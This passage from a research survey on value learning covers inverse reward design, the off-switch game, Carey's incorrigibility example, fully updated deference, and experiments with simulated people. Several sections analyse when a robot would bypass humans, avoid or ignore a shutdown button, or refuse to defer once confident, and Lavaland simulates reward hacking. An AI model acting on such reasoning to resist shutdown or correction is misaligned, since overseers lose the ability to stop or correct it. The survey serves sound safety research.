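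The robot can't learn about lava from any of these questions if the training map has no lava. Every lava weight leads to the same behaviour on that map, so Alice has nothing to compare. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the robot could also help design the environments.

He and Dragan (2021) developed this idea in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one it expects to learn most from, and the designer writes a new proxy that works there. The current reward tends to fail in these environments, so designers can see the failure before deploying the robot. He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified self-driving car that has to change lanes around other cars and obstacles.

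An obvious map for Alice's robot to propose would be one with lava. She would see her reward send the robot into the lava and write a proxy that makes it take the detour. With β = 1 and the same choice of two proxies, the robot's probability that lava is worth −10 would rise from 33% to 98%. If Alice instead kept her proxy because the red cells were harmless, the robot could stop avoiding them.

This depends on the collection containing a map with lava. He and Dragan warn that the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated if its working conditions differ drastically from everything in the collection. A simulator can arrange roads, obstacles and cars in ways no engineer would think of, but the robot can't ask Alice about lava until somebody adds lava to the simulator.

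## Whether human correction still works when the learned assumptions are wrong

Alice may not think of lava until she sees her robot heading for it. By then it is too late to write a better reward, but she can still tell the robot to stop. This only helps if the robot obeys, and a robot that treats her command as evidence about the reward might disobey if it judges its other evidence to be stronger.

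### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this decision with a very small version of CIRL. A robot is considering an action worth U points to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for U points
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, for U points, or switch the robot off, for 0
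- switch itself off, for 0

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than it could get from the other two options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how an uncertain assistant can do better by asking first. The assistant can book Alice an expensive hotel, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 points to her. Booking straight away is worth 10 points on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10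 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 points against 40.

Asking helps only because Alice's answer depends on what she wants. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 5 points in the first case, half as much as booking without asking. A robot that treats the human as part of its surroundings, like lightning that might cut its power, never gains by waiting.

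A robot that is already certain of the human's utility U has no incentive to ask the human before acting. It is indifferent between asking and acting if the human never makes mistakes, and otherwise prefers not to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from comparisons. That robot has no reason to leave its off switch enabled unless it is uncertain about what the person wants.

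### When the person might be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that its gain from waiting is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(overruled)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers depend strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the human overruled its best guess at random.

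A confident robot may stop deferring even to a very reliable person. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. For the assistant that is 90% sure, asking is worth 40.5·(1 − ε) − 0.5·ε. Neth points out that this is less than the 40 it expects from acting without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The less certain assistant would keep asking until ε reached 31%.

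This is a problem when the confidence comes from a wrong assumption. Imagine that the assistant learned from Alice's business trips, when her employer paid, and has no feature for who pays. As it sees more bookings, its range for the hotel narrows around 10 points:

| What the assistant thinks the hotel is worth | Gain from asking if Alice never errs | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|
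| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −1 to 21 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

Then Alice plans a holiday at her own expense, and the same hotel is worth −30 to her. The assistant can't represent the difference, so it still uses the last row of the table. If there is any chance she would answer wrongly, it books without asking. If she objects, it concludes she has made a mistake.

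One remedy would be to make the assistant less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how this affects the usefulness of a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty is accurate. Extra uncertainty gives it more reason to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from.

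### Obeying orders or acting on an inferred reward

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot an order at every step. One type of robot always obeys. Other types estimate the reward from the orders so far and take the best action under that estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that always obeys doesn't use what it has learned. The best policy is to act on the posterior mean of the person's preferences, which on average earns at least as much reward as obeying. The robot eventually follows an order only when the order is optimal. When the person is less reliable, the robot learns more slowly but gains more over always obeying in the long run.

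A robot that sometimes disobeys can do worse than one that always obeys if its model of human preferences is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave robots the wrong list of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the right list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter is therefore better off including too many than too few.

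A missing feature can cause a robot to disobey. Suppose a robot can carry a bowl of soup slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its reward is linear in speed, its only feature. If the weight on speed is positive, fast is best, and if the weight is negative, slow is best. Medium is never the single best choice. If a man orders medium because the soup spills at high speed and goes cold at low speed, repeating the order won't make the robot obey.

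Milli and colleagues suggest testing the robot's model before trusting it. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it also computes the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the order most probable, using that order as its only evidence. If the robot has all the relevant features, the best action under this estimate should nearly always be the one the person ordered. If the two often differ, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying after the trial. The soup robot would fail this check whenever the man ordered medium. In the simulations, robots with the check did better than unchecked ones when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

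Another advantage of the maximum-likelihood estimate is that a wrong β doesn't change which action the robot ranks best, because it scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. The posterior mean lacks this protection because β affects how much the orders count relative to the prior. The posterior mean can therefore be less safe when the robot's model is imperfect, even though it is optimal when the model is perfect.

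But the check can only find a missing feature that affects orders during the trial. In the simulations, every feature varied at random at every step, so the check soon found a missing one. The hotel assistant could pass a trial of only business trips, because Alice's employer paid for all of them.

### An error in the robot's own code

An off switch is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the mistake might be in whatever the robot uses to decide whether to obey. Carey illustrates this with the example of a robot that has the right prior but may have a sign error in its reward function.

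A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

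In 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5), the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these cases loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% earn at most 2 points each, adding at most 1.9 to the average. The average therefore can't be higher than 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the robot isn't worth using however the human gives orders.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that works after the robot has chosen the risky action but before any harm is done. If the robot treats a press as evidence about θ, the button does not stop it. The faulty robot has no hypothesis in which its formula is wrong, so even if the press convinces it that θ is 1, it expects 54 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

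A hard-coded shutdown, which the robot carries out whatever it believes, helps. The human can order the safe action and press the shutdown button if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

But this works only if the robot reaches the point where the button is available. If the faulty robot can carry out the risky action without reaching that point, it will, because it predicts that the human might otherwise shut it down. The button then no longer prevents the 5% of cases that lose 50 points, and the average is negative again.

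Carey tries two ways of changing the reward to prevent this. In the first, the designer gives the robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot no longer avoids the button, but working robots shut themselves down too, and the human gets nothing from either. The second, called utility indifference, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button has a small downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it has a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

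Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' check would miss. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action. So when the robot predicts that the person will take that action, it is always right, and it passes the trial. When it starts choosing for itself, it performs the bad version every time, and the losses have no limit. If the good version is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

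These examples show what can happen, but Carey doesn't estimate how often it would, and the 10% error rate and 50-point loss are only illustrative. The examples still explain why the earlier guarantees don't apply, since those guarantees assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system, is simple enough for engineers to verify, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but does not provide one.

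### What else deferring depends on

Neth argues that deference relies on strong assumptions even without programming errors. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may break the first assumption. Suppose an IRD robot faces lava that is worth −10, 0 or +10 to cross, staying put is worth 0, and a person answers its questions wrongly 1% of the time. If the lava is worth −10, asking loses 0.1 points on average, because the person might wrongly approve. A robot that plans for the worst reward compares −0.1 with 0 and stays put without asking. A robot that treats the three rewards as equally likely and averages over them expects about 3.3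 points from asking, so it asks. Risk-averse planning keeps a robot away from lava, but it can also discourage the robot from finding out whether the lava is harmful.

The second assumption is doubtful because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and real systems only approximate it. Neth argues that a sophisticated agent would allow for some chance of updating wrongly. However small that chance is, the agent does better to refuse free information in some situations.

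Even an agent that values information may not defer to a human, because deferring also means accepting the answer. If Alice errs 2% of the time, asking her and doing as she says is worth about 39.7 points to the assistant that is 90% sure. Listening to her and then deciding for itself is worth 40 points, but only because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

One objection is that a robot should overrule Alice when it has good reason to think she is mistaken. Neth replies that this is reassuring only if the robot has a sensible prior, which is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward. Having the robot defer was meant to avoid that difficulty. Neth accepts that robots might still defer most of the time, but notes that a single failure could be irreversible.

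The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that without this assumption, a robot may do better by bypassing a perfectly rational human. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

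| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and they average 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information makes the robot defer less, so more information does not always solve the problem.

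*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game with many rounds. If the human rejects a proposal in the first of 100 rounds and tells the robot to shut down, the robot does better to stay on, do nothing for that round and propose something else in the next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this particular problem. If questions take time and effort, though, the robot will sometimes act without asking. However, according to the post, in most of these failures the robot pauses or seeks more information and is unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected.

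### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both where the robot can get information and how accurate its uncertainty is.

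Researchers at MIRI turned this into a general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that thinks humans want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the robot starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off. The robot then rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two options equally likely.

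Suppose a robot assumes that humans want one of two products, when they actually want neither. It values making the right product at 1 point and the wrong one at 0, so guessing is worth 0.5. If it shuts down, humans will pursue what they really want, which the robot might value at 0.6, so shutting down looks better than guessing. But the robot can also refuse to shut down, work out which of the two products humans seem to want, and make it, which it values at 1 point. Once it has settled on a product, it has no further reason to defer to humans.

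If the robot expects to get the information later, it already has a reason to avoid being off when that time comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues in the post that the robot will stop investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and will then act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible.

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replies that the paperclip robot has an absurd prior, because its designer must have given zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. A robot with a broad, weak prior would narrow its beliefs gradually, act cautiously and ask permission. Refusing to shut down so that it can keep observing is also an action, so the robot should ask about that too unless it is certain the human would agree. Russell adds that a robot could do very well with a slightly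 wrong reward. If the closest reward it considers gives people 99.9% of what the true one would, they probably still get far more than they could achieve without help.

A broad prior helps the shopping robot, which stays unsure whether the man dislikes grass or wet ground and so can still learn from his objection when the path floods. The hotel assistant isn't unsure in this way, because none of the rewards it considers depends on who pays. A broad prior also doesn't protect against a wrong model of human behaviour. Russell's 99.9% has to hold in the new situation, and the assistant's reward could have been that accurate on every business trip and still have failed on the holiday.

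Russell also defends the general approach by arguing that specifying a procedure for learning what people want is much easier than specifying what they want, just as writing down a method for finding square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress, but expects any learning rule that anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off a robot with a perfect rule, but a robot whose rule was missing one line of code would not let anyone add that line.

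According to the post, the main disagreement is whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that nothing can correct. Some defenders of assistance games accept that a fully updated robot might refuse to shut down, and see no harm in this if its model is right. That makes the off switch least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when people most need it.

Some researchers therefore try to make deference independent of the learned reward. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, works on building goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a robot five objectives in strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the switch usable come first, and the task reward comes last, so no error in the task reward can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that this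 makes the robot defer in Garber and colleagues' single-round game. But the robot still has to recognise when its switch works, and a robot that confuses shutting down with some other action, as in Carey's example, could put deference first and still fail to stop.

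## Whether people have preferences about situations they have never met

A robot that defers or asks questions still relies on the person having an answer. CIRL assumes that the human knows a reward covering every state the game can reach. IRD assumes that Alice's true reward gives lava a value, even if she has never thought about it.

CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward, but this assumption can be relaxed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell points out that only the basic version of an assistance game makes it, and he cites an extension to people who don't know their own preferences. That extension uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which someone learns how good several options are by trying them. The person doesn't know the options' values at first, but each option has one. A more serious objection is that in some situations people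 may have no preferences to discover.

### Preferences built from partial models

Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody has a complete reward function. People have many partial models, each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The concepts in these models are well grounded only in standard situations. Being rich normally goes with being able to buy things and being respected, and a person may have no existing preference about a situation where it doesn't. On this view, a reward for unusual situations has to be constructed from the partial models, and there is more than one way to do it.

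Armstrong gives the example of a preference for "natural" products, where "natural" suggests that a product is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Suppose a woman pays up to £3 extra for natural food, and everything she has bought so far had either all three qualities or none. A company then starts selling meat grown in a laboratory, which is healthy and non-polluting but not traditional. She should pay £2 extra for it if each quality is worth £1 to her, but nothing extra if tradition accounts for the whole £3.

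To a robot, this looks just like the problem of the grass and the wet ground. But the man on the gravel path knew that he disliked wet shoes, whereas this woman may never have divided up her £3, in which case she has no answer to give the robot.

Armstrong contrasts two robots that ask a man what he really wants. He says money, and when they ask if he is sure, he says yes. The first robot assumes that he knows his true reward. If it started from even odds and treats each answer as independent and 95% reliable, it is now 99.7% sure that he wants money, so it stops asking and starts maximising his money. The second robot assumes that he has consulted the same partial model twice. It asks about cases in which he has money without the things that usually come with it, such as having a fortune but being unable to buy anything and being despised by everyone. Armstrong accepts that this robot may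 still fail to construct a good reward, but it will at least investigate further.

The comparison slightly understates what a robot that assumes a true reward could do. It could still treat "money" as IRD treats a proxy, as evidence only about the situations the man had in mind, and it would then ask questions similar to the other robot's. The two robots would differ mainly in how they handled conflicting answers. The first would treat the conflict as noise around a fixed value, while the second would consider that the man might not have a settled preference.

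People do sometimes give conflicting answers to equivalent questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of people's ratings, including one in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though 71% were within 15. These tests varied the wording of requests and did not place anyone in a new situation, so they support Armstrong's view only indirectly.

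Ghafouri and colleagues also explain why a better estimate of noise may not help. Suppose someone picks treatment A whenever a question mentions survival rates and treatment B whenever it mentions death rates, and three in four questions mention survival rates. The person then picks A 75% of the time, and fitting a noisily rational model with β = 1 to these choices gives A a value 1.1 points higher than B. If only half the questions mentioned survival rates, the estimated values would be equal, although the person had not changed.

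Asking people what they prefer can also create a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Preferences are likely to be weak or uncertain in a new situation, so a robot's first question might produce the preference it then records. Armstrong suggests using short hypothetical questions that disturb a person's state of mind as little as possible, and giving less weight to answers about extreme situations.

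### Ambitious and narrow value learning

A robot that only carries shopping may never need to know its owner's preferences about situations the owner has never met. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

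Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the tree-chopping agent, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning slightly differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, he defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. A utility function here is a reward function that can depend on the whole history. The aim is to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Narrow value learning aims for good behaviour in a limited domain, with no guarantee about novel circumstances. Most research on IRL is narrow in this sense. The difference is one of degree, since learning someone's taste in food involves a much smaller domain than learning their life goals.

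An ambitious system cannot check its conclusions against judgements people have already made. Shah considers novel situations particularly hard because people have not yet developed criteria for judging them. Because the system is meant to outperform people, it also needs a correct account of their mistakes.

Even unlimited data might not be enough to learn a person's values. In Shah's idealised version, researchers can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. One commenter objects that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values. Shah suggests starting from the person as they are now and adding experiences without removing any real memories, but concedes that if the commenter is right, no system that maximises a learned utility function would work.

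Narrow value learning avoids these questions by learning what people want only within a limited domain. The system can still outperform people there, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce themselves. But it has no basis for choosing outside that domain, so it needs to detect when it has left. This is difficult when everything in the new situation is familiar, as on the flooded path.

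Armstrong works on a position between the two. AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change. For example, an image classifier that recognises hot dogs may encounter a new combination of sausage and bread. It needs only a reasonable extension of its current definition, not a definition that works in every possible world. Armstrong says that sometimes one extension is clearly right and sometimes there are several. When there are several, more human feedback may not resolve the ambiguity.

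### Inferring values from other values

Most people would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never encountered one. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses this example to argue that novelty is less of an obstacle to predicting preferences than it seems. The paper uses the term "value generalization problem" for the difficulty of predicting all of a person's values from the few they have shown. It proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, so that a person's objection to the scorpion could be inferred from their concern for their health.

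De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x that o could affect, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value from x, according to the person's own beliefs.

In one of the paper's examples, Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0. She believes her chance of catching flu this winter is 15% without the vaccine and 5% with it. The vaccine then raises her expected value from −15 to −5, an impact of 10 points. If a sore arm is worth −1, getting the injection is worth 9.

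Now a painless nasal spray comes out that lowers her risk to 3%. A robot that knows why she gets vaccinated can work out that she would prefer the spray, which is worth 12 points to her, though neither of them has ever seen one. If she learned that she was immune to flu, the robot would also know to cancel the injection, which would now be worth −1. A robot that had learned only that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding would keep the appointment, because it treats vaccination as her goal rather than as a way to avoid flu.

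The inference works here, and Miriam would probably recognise the robot's answer as her own. But the robot has to know why she gets the injection, which it can't learn from her behaviour alone. If she gets it only because her employer requires it, the robot will be wrong about the spray.

The paper also defines a value as how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never considered. But if the judgement depends on how they encounter the outcome, the definition gives more than one answer. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a related case in which someone wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it will hardly affect their health. The robot could act on what this person wants now or on what they would want if they knew the truth, and the formula does not specify which.

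### When two inferences conflict

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Once connected, they would forget choosing it and believe the experiences were real. A robot that has learned that someone enjoys pleasant experiences can infer that they would want to connect. If it has also learned that they want to achieve things and be loved, not just feel as if these things were happening, it can infer that they would refuse.

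Both inferences follow the same method as the one about the nasal spray. Suppose the extra pleasure is worth 40 points. If losing contact with reality is worth −30, the person should connect, and if it is worth −50, they should not. Everyday choices reveal little about the value of losing contact with reality because people rarely have to choose between real achievements and perfect imitations of them.

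People's stated preferences about an unfamiliar situation can change with the details of the question. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers asked students to choose between reality and an experience machine, giving each student one of several versions of the question. In Nozick's version, 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 55% chose the machine when the question was about a stranger who had already spent half their life in one. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 39% of students would choose reality for themselves and the machine for the stranger.

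The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told people they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one neutral version, 59% chose to stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy highlights a more dramatic result, in which only 13% chose to leave, but that was 3 of 24 people, and De Brigard had told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison.

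De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may refuse the experience machine because of risk aversion and status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, rather than because they value reality. If so, a robot could try to correct for both and find the underlying preference. But when Weijers tried to ask a relatively unbiased version of the question, people split almost evenly. Weijers concludes that this result is not strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

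It is also debatable whether this preference is a bias, since someone might reasonably want to keep the life they have because it is theirs. A robot that subtracts this attachment as an error is making a normative assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also raises the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare them. If pleasure and contact with reality are incommensurable, there is no correct rate for trading one against the other that the robot could learn.

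### A wrong estimate or a choice made for someone

When the shopping robot takes the flooded path, it has wrongly estimated a preference the man already had. He can tell the robot it was wrong, and the robot can learn from the correction.

Where the person has no settled preference, the robot chooses on their behalf. It may still assign probabilities to several rewards, but they no longer measure how likely it is to be wrong about a fact. If it gives −30 and −50 equal odds in the machine example, connecting scores 0 on average, so a slight change to the prior determines how the person will spend the rest of their life. More data can't correct that decision if there is no fact about the person's preference to learn.

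Both sides agree about many of the worst outcomes. De Font-Reaulx argues that a robot could easily infer that people would object to an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy so much else that they value. Armstrong expects any reasonable way of combining partial preferences to rule out a future in which an AI system ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. The disagreement matters most when a person's values conflict and nobody has had to choose between them before.

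In those cases, asking people afterwards whether the robot chose well may not help. Most people who thought they were outside the machine wanted to stay out, and most who were told they were inside wanted to stay in. A robot could therefore make either choice and win majority approval. Kanwal and Tran also propose examining how a system influences people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. To apply that test, the robot would have to recognise that it was about to make such a choice and give the person a chance to make it instead.

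## Experiments with simulated people

To measure how often a robot misjudges what someone wants, an experimenter has to know what that person actually wants, which is hard with real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers would have to infer their subjects' true rewards from what the subjects do or say, and might never discover a wrong assumption in that step. Researchers also can't choose which biases a subject has. Much of the evidence on CIRL and IRD therefore comes from simulated people, which are programs that act on a reward the experimenter wrote.

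The experimenter writes the simulated person's reward, so the robot's guess can be scored exactly. But the experimenter also chooses how the simulated person departs from that reward, such as through random slips or short-sightedness. A simulation can therefore show how well a method works if people err in a particular way, but not whether real people err that way. Simulated people also have a settled preference about everything, including lava, so these experiments can't show what a robot should do when a real person has no preference. The worlds are small too, mostly grids of a few hundred squares or fewer, so these studies are early demonstrations.

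### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the story of Alice's robot into a test called Lavaland, in which a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that follows the proxy reward literally with robots that use IRD and plan for the worst plausible reward, and measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

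In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature that marks lava, but this feature is always zero in training. Another version simulates reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy by exploiting a flaw in it. It uses the two sensors described earlier, which agree throughout training but disagree about lava. In both versions, the IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot.

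The hidden-terrain version has no feature for lava. The robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants target squares to score 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and can write a proxy for these scores in two ways.

One way to make the proxy is to fit a linear formula to the raw numbers, using 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. With this proxy, IRD worked about as well as it did when the robot had convenient features. Having so many numbers probably helped, because the formula has 50 weights and three familiar terrains determine only a few combinations of them. Many sets of weights that fit the training map therefore also give lava a bad score. There is much less uncertainty about the weights when a robot sees only three colours, as in the earlier example.

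The other way is to train a classifier that labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and to attach the three scores to the labels. This was much harder for every robot. The classifier has no label for lava, so lava squares get one of the other three. If a map has five lava squares and the classifier labels each one at random, at least one will be labelled as a target 87% of the time, and the literal robot may head for it. The difficulty for the IRD robot is that it considers rewards that are linear in the raw numbers, but the behaviour it has to explain depends on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It has to find a linear reward that fits this behaviour and also work out which other rewards would fit.

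Lavaland favours cautious robots because its only unfamiliar terrain is harmful and the score ignores the length of detours. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score. In the two versions with convenient features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the proxy at random, so those results don't test IRD's assumption that designers choose proxies that work well in training. They also used these two versions to choose their planning method, which may have made the results there better than they would be elsewhere.

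More recent work measures the reward the robot earns. Liu and colleagues compared their worst-case method with ORPO, an earlier method that keeps an agent's behaviour close to a reference policy. Across a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, their method earned more on average, and its results varied less. In one version, which assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, the designer can see which features the worst-case reward depends on, and so where the agent is most vulnerable.

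### Asking a simulated designer

Active IRD lets the robot ask the designer to compare rewards. Mindermann and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In the flight-shopping task, an assistant chooses one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In Chilly World, a robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, and should stay close to the hot objects and away from the cold ones. The robot asked 20 questions about a single training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. Mindermann and colleagues measured its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the true reward.

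The first experiment compared small questions, chosen at random, with ordinary IRD, in which the designer picks from every possible proxy. A designer would normally make the ordinary IRD choice only once, but the simulated designer made it 20 times to show where the results would settle. Ordinary IRD did better at first, because choosing from the full set quickly reveals the best behaviour in training. But repeating that choice reveals little about how the designer ranks everything else, and small questions did better after as few as five answers.

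Regret fell further when the robot chose questions by how much it expected them to reveal. A search that needs little computation, because it builds each question by adding one reward at a time, did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions. Asking the designer to set a single weight also worked well, especially when the robot chose both which weight to ask about and the values of the others.

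In another test, the true reward depended on pairs of features as well as single ones. For example, a traveller might mind a stopover much more at night. With 20 features there are 190 such pairs. Although the robot asked only about linear rewards, it could still learn the true reward if it considered rewards that included these pairs. If it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it had high regret in the new environments, and more answers made it more confident without correcting its mistake, as expected with a misspecified model.

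The simulated designer made random errors with β = 0.5, and the robot assumed that same value. When Mindermann and colleagues compared questions of different sizes, they also assumed that people answer long questions as accurately as short ones, which they call unrealistic. The new environments rearranged familiar features without adding any, so good results there are evidence that the robot can handle new combinations of features, but not that it can handle a new feature such as lava.

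### Demonstrations meant to teach

The first CIRL experiment tested whether a robot learns more from a person who teaches than from one who just does the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid for half the available time. They then placed the robot at a random point on the same grid and let it act alone. Each reward feature was strongest at one point on the grid and faded with distance.

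The expert demonstrator heads for the best spot on the grid and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is but almost nothing about the others. If the best spot is worth 1 point per step and a spot on the far side of the grid is worth 0.9, a robot that later starts beside the 0.9 spot may waste most of its time crossing the grid. An instructive demonstrator visits both spots so that the robot learns about each.

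To produce instructive demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the route ξ that maximises

θ·φ(ξ) − η·‖φ̄(θ) − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the route's reward. The second penalizes the demonstrator when the route's features differ from φ̄(θ), the average features the robot would expect from a person with reward θ. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be informative.

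"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 sampled reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, and to estimates closer to the true reward on two other measures. This happened even though the robot used ordinary IRL, which doesn't assume that the person is trying to teach. However, the simulated person knew exactly how the robot would interpret each route, which a real person would have to guess.

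Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards that share the same best route. When the robot expects moderate noise, the person can use small differences between routes to teach it which reward is right.

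### Cooking with the wrong kind of partner

In that experiment, only the person adapted. Malik and colleagues varied how both the person and the robot behaved in a simulated kitchen. The person wants a certain recipe, but the robot doesn't know which one. At each step, each can prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait. They score 1 if they end up with the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

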